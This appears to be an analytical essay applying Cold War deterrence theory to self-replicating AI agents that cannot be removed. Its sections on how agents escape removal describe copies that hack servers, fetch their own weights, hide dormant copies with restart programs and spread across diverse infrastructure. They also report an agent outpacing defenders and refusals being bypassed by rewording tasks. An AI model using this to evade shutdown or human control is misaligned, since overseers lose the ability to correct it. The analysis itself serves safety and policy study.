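# Deterrence by denial and deterrence by punishment for AI agents that cannot be destroyed

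## Denial, punishment, brute force and the power to hurt

Deterrence means getting an opponent not to do something by changing what it expects to happen if it does. A defender can make the attempt likely to fail, which is deterrence by denial, or threaten a loss that will follow whether or not the attempt succeeds, which is deterrence by punishment. A bank vault deters mostly by denial and a prison sentence mostly by punishment. Glenn Snyder, an American political scientist, drew the distinction in 1959 with nuclear-armed states in mind, and strategists have since applied it to terrorism, cyberattacks and attacks in space.

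An AI agent may be a different kind of opponent. Software is easy to copy, and an agent with enough copies on enough machines might be impossible to remove for good. What could still deter such an agent depends on how much of deterrence theory assumes a power to destroy, which can't be judged until the theory's main concepts are clear.

### The agent and its copies

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a payment account, that takes a series of steps toward a goal without a person directing each one. The model is a large file of numbers. Anyone with the file and suitable hardware can start one instance or ten thousand, and each instance builds up its own working data, such as notes, passwords and half-finished tasks. A copy is one instance, running or stored, together with the data it needs to continue its work. The agent is all the copies that pursue the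 same aims and act together, treated as a single decision-maker.

Saying that an AI agent "wants" or "expects" something is a simplification, much like saying "Moscow wants" or "Washington fears". Here, such words mean only that the agent's choices vary with the chances and payoffs it estimates, whether or not it feels anything.

### Snyder's two kinds of deterrence

When Snyder (1961) expanded the argument into a book, *Deterrence and Defense*, strategic writers tended to treat deterrence and defence as separate subjects, while ordinary talk blurred them together. Snyder wanted to put both in one framework and still keep them distinct. Defence reduces an enemy's capability to do harm, while deterrence works on the enemy's intentions. Military forces therefore have deterrent value to the extent that they make an enemy move less likely. Yamashita, in *Glenn Snyder's Deterrence Theory and NATO's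 Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War*, quotes Snyder's passage and explains it as a contrast between a psychological effect and a physical one.

A country may be able to stop an invasion but unable to devastate the invader's homeland, or the reverse. Torsvoll (2017), in a review also titled *Deterrence and Defense*, notes that the separation between these two abilities became clearest once nuclear weapons were prominent in world politics. Snyder therefore wanted planners to value every force both by how much it lowers the probability of an attack and by how much it reduces the damage if one occurs.

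Within deterrence, Snyder then separated denial from punishment. *Beyond deterrence* (Zilincik and Sweijs, 2023) quotes a 1960 article that ties denial to land, saying a state achieves it by "having military forces which can block the enemy's military forces from making territorial gains". In Torsvoll's summary, the book defines denial more broadly, as the effort to make an opponent believe that it cannot achieve its aim or has little chance of doing so. Punishment is the threat of unacceptable damage in reply to an unwanted act. Denial therefore lowers the opponent's expected chance of success, while punishment raises the harm it expects from trying. The broader definition also covers objectives other than territory, such as money, computing power or access to a laboratory's network.

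In Yamashita's table based on Snyder's 1959 monograph, punishment usually has a low probability of being carried out but would do very high damage, while denial has a high probability and does less damage. An attacker can also estimate the damage from denial more easily. Yamashita attributes the low probability of punishment to the defender's fear of retaliation, since a government hesitates to launch a nuclear strike on an enemy that can respond in kind. These differences reflect the Cold War, when conventional armies were the means of denial and nuclear missiles the means of punishment. They do not follow from the definitions, since a punishment can be small and nearly certain, like a parking fine. Whether the same pattern holds for AI agents is an open question.

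Snyder did not think the line between denial and punishment was perfectly sharp. Troops who hold a border also kill people attacking it, so a successful defence punishes the attackers as well as stopping them.

### Schelling's contrast

Thomas Schelling, an economist who turned to nuclear strategy in the same period, drew a different distinction. *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of his book *Arms and Influence* (Schelling, 1966), starts from the difference between taking something and making someone give it up. A strong enough army can seize, expel, disarm, confine or exterminate, whatever the enemy would prefer. This is brute force, and Schelling observes that it also works against weeds and floods, which have no preferences.

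Schelling calls the capacity to hurt "the power to hurt" and treats it as bargaining power. Burning a village's crops feeds nobody, so apart from revenge or sport it is useful only if somebody changes course to avoid more of it. Hurting therefore requires a victim that "can feel pain or has something to lose". An AI agent with no feelings may still meet the second condition if it holds servers, funds or unfinished projects that its choices tend to protect.

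Two armies cannot both overpower each other, because one's strength offsets the other's, but two countries can both hurt each other badly. Brute force succeeds when it is used, while the power to hurt works best when held in reserve. Prison can serve either purpose. A government that wants to keep criminals off the streets measures success by how many it has locked up, while one that wants to frighten people out of crime measures it by how few it has to lock up. Shutting down copies of an AI agent can likewise be a way to shrink the agent or a warning of the punishment for the next offence.

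Using the power to hurt also requires conditions that brute force does not. The threatener must know what the other side values. The other side must understand which behaviour will bring the harm and believe that it can avoid the harm by complying, a belief that strategists call assurance. The two sides' interests also cannot be wholly opposed, or no bargain would be possible.

Schelling's example of the Comanches is relevant to an opponent that nobody can eliminate. Hunting them down to exterminate them was brute force, while raiding their villages so that the survivors would behave was coercion, which relies on the power to hurt. The dead might have looked the same either way. Extermination is therefore one form of brute force, along with confining an enemy, denying it access and frustrating its attack. An AI agent with too many copies to hunt down cannot be exterminated, but whether the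 other forms of brute force would still work against it, and whether anyone would still have the power to hurt it, are separate questions.

A threat has to affect whoever makes the decision, and they may not be the people it hurts most. Schelling's example is the bombing of London in 1940. The bombs terrified the people under them, but Churchill's government saw them as a cause of inefficiency, because they disrupted transport and kept people from work, and a few casualties were not going to sway its decisions. Similarly, deleting one copy of an AI agent that has many may end everything that copy was doing but only slightly reduce the agent's workforce.

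### Where the two distinctions part

Snyder's distinction between denial and punishment corresponds poorly to Schelling's distinction between brute force and the power to hurt. Both of Snyder's categories are kinds of deterrence, which succeeds only if the opponent decides not to act. Schelling was classifying uses of force, and brute force gets its result whatever the opponent decides. A defender who is blocking an attack is using brute force, and deterrence has already failed. The same defences deter only if the opponent foresees being blocked and therefore does not attack. Deterrence by denial is thus the threat of successful brute resistance, while deterrence by punishment is the threat to use the power to hurt.

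Suppose an AI agent could try to move money out of a company's account. If a transfer limit stops the money from leaving, the company is using brute force. If the agent knows about the limit and therefore never tries, the limit has deterred it by denial. If the company has no limit but warns that any theft will end the agent's access to the company's computers, and the agent holds back because of the warning, the company has deterred it by punishment. A secret limit would protect the money as well as a public one, but it could not deter anyone until someone ran into it.

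Military writers have long used "denial" in two senses, which Zilincik (2026), in *Legacies Worth Considering*, traces to separate traditions. Nuclear strategists took denial to mean frustrating what an adversary wants in order to change its mind, and they favoured doing it openly. Naval strategists took it to mean restricting an adversary's freedom to move and act. Changing the adversary's mind was secondary for them, and a surprise strike was acceptable. A society that recovers quickly from terrorist attacks achieves only the first kind of denial, because the terrorists miss their objective but remain free to attack. For an AI agent, the corresponding choice is between keeping it out of a system and making sure it gains little by getting in.

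"Coercion" also has a broader and a narrower sense. *Coercion Theory*, Biddle's introduction for military officers, treats threats of denial and threats of punishment as methods of coercion, as do many scholars. Schelling describes coercion more narrowly, as depending on harm that the victim can avoid by giving way, which excludes deterrence by denial. The narrower sense is more useful for an opponent that cannot be destroyed, because it groups together the methods that depend on a bargain. Denial needs no bargain. A vault door can deter robbers without its owner having to promise to spare people who leave it alone, or convince them that he would have the nerve to use it.

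Schelling remarks in passing that a threat of pure damage "will not work against an unmanned vehicle". In 1966 such a vehicle could not weigh damage to itself against the right of way. An AI agent may well be able to do this, and then threats can influence it. If it cannot, or if it weighs badly, a barrier will still stop it even though a threat will not. Zilincik and Sweijs, citing Snyder, list this among the advantages of denial, because the forces meant to deter remain useful for defence if deterrence fails.

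Schelling coined the word compellence for a strategy related to deterrence, using threats or limited harm to get an opponent to do something or stop doing it. Keeping an agent from copying itself onto a hospital's servers is deterrence, while getting it to leave servers it already occupies is compellence. In deterrence the harm comes if the opponent acts, but in compellence, Biddle explains, it usually continues until the opponent acts. Even strong states have a mediocre record with compellence. Biddle reports that Alexander Downes reviewed five empirical studies and put the success rate at about 35 percent.

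### The deterrence condition

A short inequality holds most of this together. Let *b* be what the agent gains if the act succeeds and *p* the chance that it succeeds. Let *a* be the cost of making the attempt, *q* the chance that punishment follows, and *h* the loss the punishment brings. On average, acting is then worth *p·b* − *a* − *q·h*. Set the value of doing nothing at zero, and the agent refrains when

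*p·b* < *a* + *q·h*

Denial lowers *p*, and punishment raises *q* or *h*. A defence that makes each attempt take more resources raises *a*, which is one place where Snyder's distinction between denial and punishment is unclear. The encyclopedia article *Deterrence theory* gives a simpler version that compares the probability and harm of the threat with the probability and benefit of the act, and has no separate term for the resources an attempt takes. Another version, which Yamashita takes from the political scientist Alexander George, uses one probability, so the attacker either suffers retaliation or gets the benefit. Success and punishment need separate probabilities here, because an agent can steal the money and still lose its access afterwards.

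Take a gain of 100 and a cost of 5 for each attempt.

| Situation | *p* | *q* | *h* | *p·b* | *a* + *q·h* | The agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence and no threat | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 5 | acts |
| Denial | 0.04 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 5 | refrains |
| Punishment | 0.5 | 0.5 | 100 | 50 | 55 | refrains |
| Punishment, less likely | 0.5 | 0.4 | 100 | 50 | 45 | acts |
| Some of each | 0.3 | 0.3 | 100 | 30 | 35 | refrains |

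With an even chance of success and no threat of punishment, the agent acts. A defence that cuts its chance of success to 0.04 deters it, and so does an even chance of losing 100. The last row combines a weaker defence and a weaker threat, which deter the agent together but not separately. With the defence alone (*p* = 0.3), its expected gain is 30 and its expected loss is 5. With the threat alone (*p* = 0.5), they are 50 and 35.

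Deterrence by denial is harder to achieve than the denial row suggests. Without punishment, the agent refrains only if *p* is below *a*/*b*, which here is 0.05. A defence that stops nine attempts in ten leaves *p* at 0.1, so the attempt is still worth making. If attempts cost nothing, the agent will try whenever it has any chance of success. Denial therefore relies on the cost of trying, which may be very small for software.

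Deterrence by punishment depends on the chance of punishment, *q*, multiplied by the loss it would inflict, *h*. At *p* = 0.5, *q·h* has to exceed 45, and a defender can reach that with a likely moderate loss or an unlikely enormous one. If the chance of punishment is only one in a hundred, the loss has to exceed 4,500, and the agent must have that much to lose. The loss must also depend on whether the agent commits the act. Harm it would suffer either way cancels out when it compares its options, which is Schelling's point about assurance expressed as arithmetic.

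All five quantities in the inequality are the agent's estimates, which fits the strategist Karl Mueller's remark, quoted by Biddle, that deterrence "happens in the mind of the potential aggressor". Suppose the true chance of success is 0.04 but the agent puts it at 0.5. The agent will try and almost certainly fail, so the defence will have worked without deterring the attack. If the true chance is 0.5 but the agent puts it at 0.04, it will leave alone a target it had an even chance of taking.

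## What it means for an AI agent to be impossible to destroy

An AI agent cannot be destroyed if no available action permanently removes every copy of it. Whether an agent meets this definition depends largely on what must remain for it to count as having survived, because software can lose its body, memories and intentions one at a time, whereas a person who lives through an attack keeps all three together.

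### Four things that might survive

A running copy of an agent is a process taking actions on some machine, and switching off the machine ends it. The stored weights, meaning the model file, may still be on the disk and can stay there unused for years. The agent's memory and plans are in its copies' working data, which might include a log of the warnings it has received. The agent's aims can outlast all of these if a successor, even one built on a different model, adopts them.

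Researchers who study self-replication don't always count memory among the parts that must be copied. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as deploying a complete, working replica without human supervision, and lists the parts as model weights, application code and runtime environment (the supporting software a model needs). A replica could therefore meet the definition without knowing anything about what the original had been doing.

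*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment at the research group Palisade in which AI models broke into test servers and set up working copies of a model there. Qwen models, whose weights anyone can download, copied their own weights to the servers, along with their harness (the program that connects a model to its tools) and their prompt. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they installed a copy of Qwen instead. Those runs made no new copy of Claude or GPT, but the installed Qwen model could continue the job.

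A stored file of weights makes no choices, so nobody can deter it, and it does no harm until somebody runs it. A deterrer has to deal with running copies that have aims, and those copies can take account of an earlier threat only if they remember it. A successor with the original's aims but not its memory could be as dangerous as the original, and the deterrer would have to warn it again.

If surviving weights were enough to make an AI agent impossible to destroy, popular open-weight models would already qualify. Their developers publish the weights, people all over the world download them, and no one can recall every copy. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) says defenders also can't patch weaknesses in these models, because they no longer host them.

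But these downloads are not a single agent. One copy may be helping with homework while another, with no connection to it, writes phishing emails. Copies with identical weights can even behave in opposite ways when given much the same job. In the first round of Palisade's tests, the largest Qwen model refused to take part in 77 of 124 runs, but in most of the others it broke into the server and took full control of it. The refusals were inconsistent, and the researchers could get around them by describing the task differently. Copies with the same weights can evidently have different aims, because so much depends on the instructions each one receives.

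An agent built on an open-weight model has a backup of its weights that the public maintains. In a minority of successful runs, the agent fetched the weights from Hugging Face, a public website for sharing models, although nobody had suggested this. To destroy such an agent, a defender would have to remove its running copies, memory, plans and instructions, but not the weights. That may not be easier than removing the weights, because a prompt and a few pages of notes would fit almost anywhere, while the weights of the largest Qwen model took up about 119 gigabytes.

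### The arithmetic of removing every copy

Suppose a defender tries to remove *n* copies and succeeds with each with probability *r*, independently of the others. The chance of removing all of them is *r*ⁿ, which falls quickly as *n* grows, even for a very good defender. The middle column below uses *r* = 0.99.

| Copies | Chance of removing all, one by one | Same, with a 5% chance of a shared weakness |
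|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99% |
| 10 | 90% | 91% |
| 100 | 37% | 40% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 5% |

If the agent has 1,000 copies, the defender removes 990 on average and has about one chance in 23,000 of removing them all. The agent will almost certainly survive, but with only about ten copies.

The last column adds the possibility that one action removes every copy at once, perhaps because they all run software with the same flaw. If such a weakness exists and the defender can use it with probability *s*, the chance of removing every copy becomes *s* + (1 − *s*)·*r*ⁿ. This chance never drops below *s*, however many copies the agent makes, and going from 1,000 copies to a million would make this agent almost no safer. To become safer, it would need copies that run different software, rely on different suppliers and sit in places with separate power grids.

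The size of *s* therefore matters more than the number of copies. Copies of an AI agent have a lot in common by default. Palisade's replicas ran the same weights on similar hardware, and a company that rents out servers can close many accounts in an afternoon. But Air and colleagues found that the agents moved files by several different methods and set up each machine differently, so a defender looking for one pattern would miss some of them.

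Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, looks for the shared weakness in physical infrastructure. To operate worldwide, an AI system would need data centres, networks, autonomous robots, production facilities, and power generation and distribution, though some of these might be enough to keep it going in one region. A defender could act against many copies at once through any of the five.

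Independence can also fail in the agent's favour. An attack on one copy may alert the rest, which lowers *r* for later attempts. *r* will also differ between copies. The chance of total removal is then the product of the separate chances, so it is zero if the defender cannot reach even one copy. For example, a defender who could remove 999 copies with certainty would still fail if the last were on an unplugged disk that nobody knew about.

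### When copies multiply

So far we have assumed a fixed number of copies, but surviving copies may be able to make new ones. Suppose each copy makes new copies at an average rate *g* and is removed at an average rate *d*. If *d* is at least as high as *g*, the agent eventually dies out, however many copies it starts with. If *g* is higher, the agent may still die out, or the number of copies may grow without limit.

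The chance of dying out from a single copy, *x*, follows from asking what happens to that copy first. Either the defender removes it, with probability *d*/(*d* + *g*), or it makes another copy, with probability *g*/(*d* + *g*). In the second case there are two copies, and both lines of descent must die out, which has probability *x*². So

*x* = *d*/(*d* + *g*) + *x*²·*g*/(*d* + *g*)

The equation has two solutions, *x* = 1 and *x* = *d*/*g*, and when *g* is higher than *d*, the smaller one, *d*/*g*, is correct. If there are *n* copies at the start, the chance that all *n* lines die out is (*d*/*g*)ⁿ.

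If a defender removes nine copies for every ten the agent makes, so that *d*/*g* = 0.9, an agent with one copy has a 90 percent chance of dying out. With 10 copies the chance is 35 percent, and with 50 it is about 0.5 percent. A spreading agent is therefore easiest to destroy at the very beginning, when it has few copies. Gruetzemacher describes this period qualitatively, as a short window in which a capable system has escaped control but has not yet established redundant copies and still relies on computers that people can identify.

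The formula is also more encouraging for defenders than *r*ⁿ in one respect, because they do not have to find every copy in one sweep. They have to keep removing copies faster than the agent makes them, which they can do by slowing the copying, speeding up the removal, or both.

The formula makes two unrealistic assumptions. It treats each copy's fate as independent, so it is unreliable when copies share a weakness, as *r*ⁿ is. It also assumes an endless supply of machines. In a finite world the number of copies levels off, and a long enough run of bad luck will eventually wipe out any population, but this can take so long that it makes no practical difference.

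Dormant copies pose a different problem because they neither multiply nor attract attention. Gruetzemacher separates containment, which stops a runaway system from operating freely, from neutralization, which prevents its return. A capable agent might hide copies of its weights across many consumer devices, along with a small program that restarts it once the emergency measures end. This is conjecture, and nobody has reported an agent doing it. But it shows why the definition includes "for good", since a defender who counts only running copies could reach zero, switch everything back on and face the same agent again.

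### How close real systems are

AI models have quickly improved at the skills that replication requires, at least in tests. AISI measures these skills with a set of 20 tasks called RepliBench, which includes buying computing power from a cloud provider and passing the identity checks needed for financial services. On 11 of the tasks, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60 percent of the time.

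The tasks are simplified, and AISI judged that models were "currently unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions", where they would have to complete the whole sequence undetected. The best models could often obtain money and computing power, but they struggled to install themselves on new machines and to keep their access, which are the abilities that determine *g* and *d*. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* quotes the institute as saying there is "not yet evidence" that models are trying to replicate of their own accord.

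Palisade's May 2026 experiment tested the installation step more fully. Air and colleagues counted a run as successful only if the new copy answered requests on the server that the agent had broken into. Excluding refusals, Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6 percent of runs, and Claude Opus 4.6, released nine months later, in 81 percent. The success rate for OpenAI's models rose from 0 percent with GPT-5 to 33 percent with GPT-5.4. A much smaller Qwen model, running on a single data-centre chip, also reached 33 percent.

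The copies could make further copies. In one run, the small Qwen model started on a machine in Canada and spread to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help after the first prompt. The researchers then stopped it. In separate tests with the largest Qwen model, success rates fell from 19 percent on the first server to 9 percent on the second and 6 percent on the third. Each server had a different flaw, though, so the decline does not show that later copies were less able.

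Suppose each attempt takes an hour, near the top of the range Palisade observed, and 6 percent of attempts succeed. Suppose also that defenders take ten days on average to remove a copy, which is roughly how long companies typically take just to detect an intrusion, according to a figure Air and colleagues cite. Then *d*/*g* in the growth formula is about 0.07, and even an agent with a single copy would have only a 7 percent chance of dying out.

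That result depends on conditions the researchers supplied. Palisade built the servers to be easy to break into and gave them none of the usual defences, such as firewalls and intrusion detection. The prompt named each target. Every server had a chip powerful enough to run the model, which few machines on the public internet have. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory is probably finding machines that are both suitable and vulnerable. If an agent runs out of such machines, *g* drops to zero, however skilled the agent is.

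A low success rate is less of an obstacle if copies can keep trying. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes a self-spreading program, driven by an AI model, that researchers released from one machine into an isolated virtual network. Individual attempts to break in often failed, but the program had no central point of control, so active copies could keep returning to difficult targets until an attempt worked. Although this was also a test network, the result is evidence that a population of copies can be much harder to stop than any one of them.

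A spreading agent also has to keep running when people try to remove it. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, described this danger in 2024 as "rogue replication", which Air and colleagues summarise as autonomous agents acquiring resources and evading shutdown. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined a related possibility inside AI companies, a "rogue deployment" in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how the companies monitored them. METR concluded that agents at these companies could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them highly robust.

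METR's report is not a full audit, because the companies could redact their own information and withdraw from the exercise without announcement. It also predates the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, and METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months. Still, an agent hidden in a company's own data centre is about as easy to destroy as an agent with many copies can be, because one owner controls all the machines.

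Much less is known about removing an agent that has already spread around the world. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), from the American research organisation RAND, considers three drastic measures that a country might in principle take quickly and alone. The first is a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy from a nuclear explosion far above the ground that damages electronics over a wide area. The second is shutting down the global internet, and the third is releasing specialised AI tools against the rogue system.

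None of these would dependably remove every copy. Gruetzemacher reports that Vermeer thinks shutting down the whole internet would be particularly difficult. A partial shutdown would disrupt the agent but probably not stop it from spreading. The specialised tools might include a program that hunts down rogue copies, or "digital vermin" that multiply quickly and compete with the agent for computing resources. Vermeer is unsure whether the vermin could compete successfully, and a hunting program might need almost as much freedom as the agent. All of this remains hypothetical. Vermeer complained to Vox that people "throw out these wild options as viable possibilities" for a human response.

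### How literally to take it

Literal indestructibility is an idealization, like a frictionless surface in physics. Every copy of an agent depends on hardware that needs electricity and eventually wears out. An agent that cannot make chips or generate power relies on people to do both, even if they don't know they are helping it. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, warn that economic sanctions, legal liability and even military force may lose their effect once an AI system can replicate, manipulate information and secure its own computing power or energy. Of these abilities, replication is the one researchers have demonstrated, under favourable conditions. Securing an independent supply of energy or chips would be far harder, and without one, all the agent's copies share a weakness that making more copies cannot remove.

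The first reason to take the assumption seriously is the harm that destroying an agent could cause. Switching off the power would stop almost any AI agent, but it would also stop hospitals, water pumps and food deliveries. Gruetzemacher expects an emergency shutdown of power and production to harm billions of people, and would reserve it for a threat to human control itself. Governments would find it hard to order a shutdown on uncertain evidence. An agent could thus be safe from destruction long before it owned a power station, because nobody would accept the harm of destroying it.

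Trends in hardware and software could make agents harder to destroy. Air and colleagues note that the two smaller Qwen models that replicated in their tests are small enough for the best consumer graphics cards. If capable agents can run on home computers, defenders will have to reach millions of private machines as well as close a few hundred data centres. Deleting a dangerous model that a company has kept to itself may also delay the threat only briefly, since AISI estimated in late 2025 that openly available models were only four to eight months behind the best closed ones. Anthropic and OpenAI have both stopped treating autonomous replication as a capability that by itself triggers stricter safeguards.

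Preparations such as stocks of food and medicine, backup power for hospitals and manual controls for essential services would make a drastic shutdown less deadly, so a government might actually carry one out. Gruetzemacher also proposes designing systems around physical and mathematical limits that no software can get past, so that an agent would have fewer ways to entrench itself.

The actions available to a government also depend on what the agent does. No government would black out a continent to get rid of an agent that steals a little computing time, but one might do so to stop an agent that was about to seize control of the country. An agent with the same copies on the same machines could therefore be impossible to destroy while it caused only moderate harm, but possible to destroy if it attempted something catastrophic.

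## Whether coercion needs the power to destroy

If nobody can destroy an AI agent, it may seem to follow that nobody can deter it. The argument has three premises:

1. To deter an agent, someone has to threaten it with a loss that it fears.
2. The only loss that counts is destruction.
3. Nobody can destroy this agent.

On this argument, deterrence collapses once an agent has enough copies in enough places.

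The claim that deterrence needs a feared loss leaves out deterrence by denial. So the argument rules out at most deterrence by punishment, and only if destruction is the only loss that can deter.

### How large a loss has to be

Under the deterrence condition, the punishment has to outweigh the gain but need not be the worst imaginable. The agent in the earlier example gives up 5 for an even chance of gaining 100, so it refrains once the expected punishment exceeds 45. Suppose everything the agent has, including its prospects of achieving its aims, is worth 1,000 to it. A government that could destroy the agent would need a chance of doing so above 4.5 percent to deter it. If the government could take only a tenth of what the agent has, it would need a chance above 45 percent. If it could take only 40, it would fail to deter the agent even if the punishment were certain.

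The power to destroy is useful because even a small chance of destruction can be enough to deter. But some prizes are so large that no threat is enough. If this agent had an even chance of gaining 10,000, it would do better to risk everything it has, so even a government that could destroy it could not deter it by punishment. Indestructibility makes a difference only for prizes of intermediate size. Suppose punishment is certain, but the most anyone can take from the agent is 600 of its 1,000. That threat deters acts whose expected gain, after the cost of trying, is below 600. A threat of destruction would also deter acts worth between 600 and 1,000, but neither threat would deter acts worth more than 1,000.

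The figure of 1,000 already includes whatever the agent might have achieved later, so the fact that a destroyed agent can't pursue anything doesn't make destruction different in kind from other losses. If destruction were infinitely bad for the agent, it would refuse even the slightest risk of it, however large the reward. People accept small risks of death when they cross a road, and there is no obvious reason to expect software to refuse such risks.

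To coerce an opponent, a defender who can destroy it must still make the destruction depend on what the opponent does. In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, Schelling writes that the prospect of certain death "may stun him, but it gives him no choice". An agent that expects people to hunt down every copy whatever it does has nothing more to lose by attacking them. Trying to exterminate an agent may therefore make it harder to deter. If the attempt fails, as it probably would against an agent with thousands of copies, the surviving copies will have little reason to think that restraint would protect them.

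Keeping enemies alive can also be useful, because their captor can go on threatening to harm them. Schelling contrasts two strategies attributed to Genghis Khan. Early in his career, he killed defeated enemies because he believed they could never become friends. Later, he forced captives, including children and elderly fathers, to march ahead of his army as the first potential victims of any resistance.

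Opponents who can't eliminate each other have often relied on the power to hurt. Schelling writes that for many years the Greeks and Turks on Cyprus could hurt each other indefinitely, although neither could take or hold what it wanted by force or protect itself from the other's violence. In Palestine in the late 1940s, the Jews could not expel the British, but the pain and fear they caused through terrorism eventually influenced British decisions. Cyprus shows only that the power to hurt can outlast a military stalemate. Palestine is better evidence that this power can change an opponent's decisions, but the British were giving up a distant territory, and an agent may be less willing to give up something central to its aims.

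### What destroying an opponent adds

A better argument for the importance of destruction is that destroying an opponent ends the contest and leaves the opponent unable to retaliate, while a smaller punishment may do neither.

For most of history, armies dealt with the danger of retaliation before they started punishing people. Schelling describes a Persian commander in Asia Minor who drove off the enemy's soldiers and then burned the villages. He sent prisoners into the hills to warn the people there that he would burn their villages and crops too unless they submitted. Schelling calls military victory "the price of admission", and the commander got what he wanted from the threat that followed. A victor loses little by punishing a disarmed population, so his threats are easy to believe. He doesn't need advanced weapons either. Schelling says there is little that nuclear weapons can do to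 defenceless people that can't be done with an ice pick.

Nuclear weapons let a country devastate an enemy without defeating its army first, and the enemy might be able to do the same in return. An indestructible AI agent would create a similar problem, because its surviving copies could retaliate against anyone who punished it. Fear of retaliation could reduce *q*, the chance that punishment follows, as it did for nuclear threats in the Cold War. That would make deterrence by punishment harder, but losses other than destruction would still count.

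The punisher needs an opponent that can't retaliate effectively, and destroying it is only one way to ensure that. A hospital with offline backups and manual controls could cut off a misbehaving agent without worrying much about retaliation. The agent would still have all its copies, but it would have lost most of its power to hurt the hospital.

It may also be possible to punish the agent without fighting it first. In 1868, General Sheridan planned to attack the Cheyennes in their winter camps, when they could not easily move their animals and villages. Caesar kept several hundred hostages from unreliable tribes in Gaul so he could threaten those tribes without first sending an expedition. A bank that holds an agent's money is in a somewhat similar position to Caesar's, because it can freeze the account with a single command, whatever the agent's copies are doing elsewhere. Whether this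 would matter to the agent depends on what it values.

In these historical cases, the victims were much weaker than the people punishing them. Schelling notes that the Plains Indians typically couldn't afford enough ammunition for target practice. The cases show that a punisher can sometimes do without a decisive victory, but they provide little evidence about punishing an opponent that can hit back hard.

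Destruction also ends the contest, and that advantage is harder to replace. But military victory has often been less final than it looks. Schelling points out that Soviet forces crushed Budapest in 1956, about ten years after the victory that brought them there. Rulers who leave a population alive have to go on deterring it, just as police have to go on deterring crime. With an indestructible agent, defenders would have to sustain monitoring and punishment for as long as the agent lasted, and the agent would have to believe they would. An effort that a government could keep up for only a few months would be of limited use.

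### Slantchev's model of hurting without winning

*The Power to Hurt* (Slantchev, 2003) uses a mathematical model to test whether threats of harm still work when nobody can win. The model makes fighting as unattractive as possible. Two states share a fixed income, and fighting only reduces what each receives. Neither can conquer the other or seize any of its share. Both know everything relevant about each other, which rules out the common explanation that wars start because states misjudge each other's strength or resolve.

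In each round, one state proposes a way to divide the income. If the other accepts, that division is permanent and the game ends. If it refuses, both states decide at the same time whether to attack. Each collects its existing share for that round if neither attacks, and both collect less if either does. The state that refused then makes the next proposal, and they keep taking turns until they agree. Both prefer income now to income later, though in the cases that matter here they are fairly patient.

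Slantchev looks for equilibria, which are combinations of strategies where neither side can do better by changing only its own. In one equilibrium, both states keep their existing shares and never fight. In others, one state gets a larger share simply because it can hurt the other.

One state, B, demands a larger share from the other, A, and attacks whenever A rejects its offer. Attacking also hurts B, so A might expect B to back down. But under these strategies, both sides return to the original shares if B fails to attack when it should. B would then lose the better deal it was about to get, so if it is patient enough, it prefers to carry out the threat. A can foresee this and accepts B's offer immediately. The threat therefore works without any fighting, even though B could never have destroyed A.

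Suppose, for illustration, that two states equally split an income of 100 per round, that either can hold the other down to 10 by attacking, and that each values next round's income at 90 percent of this round's. Under Slantchev's formulas, the worst settlement that either state can be made to accept is then about 31, which leaves the other with 69. A state can therefore be made to give up more than a third of its income to an opponent that can't eliminate it, which is a counterexample to the claim that coercion needs the power to destroy.

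The same threats can also keep a pointless war going. Suppose both sides expect that whoever stops fighting first will have to accept its worst settlement. They could then fight for three rounds, receiving nothing, and afterwards return to 50 each. With later income discounted, this averages about 36 per round for each side over all future rounds, while stopping early is worth at most about 33. So both keep fighting, even though they would have done better to agree on 50 at the start.

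Slantchev sees this pattern in the Vietnam War. The American and North Vietnamese governments each believed that making peace too early would mean accepting a much worse settlement, so neither seriously tried to negotiate while Lyndon Johnson was president. A government and an AI agent could get stuck in the same way if each thought the other would respond to an offer to stop by demanding more.

The model proves that such outcomes are possible, but it doesn't show how likely they are. Peace is also an equilibrium, as are many patterns of occasional fighting. Slantchev concedes that so many equilibria make the model hard to test against real wars. The results also depend on the assumption that an agreement lasts for ever. Neither a government nor an AI agent could count on the other to keep one for ever, and a settlement that might collapse next month is worth less to both.

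### How defence can replace disarmament

In Slantchev's model, a state's bargaining position depends both on how badly it can hurt its opponent and on how badly its opponent can hurt it. A defender can therefore improve its position without damaging its opponent. Suppose that in the model's numerical example, B is a human institution and A is an AI agent. If better defences raise B's income under attack from 10 to 30, the best settlement A can extract falls from 69 to about 59, while the worst settlement B can impose on A stays at 31. B gains much of what it would have gained by disarming A, without shutting down any copy of A.

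This supports Slantchev's broader conclusion that states often stop fighting because they can no longer hurt the enemy, even if they still have an army. NATO's air campaign over Kosovo is one of the examples. Because NATO relied on air strikes, the Yugoslav leader, Slobodan Milošević, had little opportunity to inflict the casualties that might have made Western governments more accommodating. A ground invasion would have given him that opportunity, even if NATO had been certain to win.

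Japan's surrender in August 1945 is a more disputed example. Japan still had more than two million armed men and held its main islands. Its military leaders no longer expected to win, but they hoped to kill enough invading troops to get better terms. In Slantchev's account, they gave up this hope mainly because the Soviet Union entered the war and quickly routed a Japanese army in Manchuria. Slantchev acknowledges that the standard explanation gives more weight to the atomic bombs, and Schelling calls the bombs the great exception to the rule that military victory decided the world wars. On either explanation, Japan surrendered before its enemies had destroyed its capacity to fight.

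The Vietnam War is the closest parallel to an AI agent with many copies, and it is less encouraging for defenders. North Vietnam had a farming economy with few targets worth bombing, simple and easily repaired infrastructure, and steady supplies from the Soviet Union and China. American bombing caused great suffering but didn't force the North Vietnamese government to give in. North Vietnam could keep killing American soldiers, and the American public eventually refused to accept the losses.

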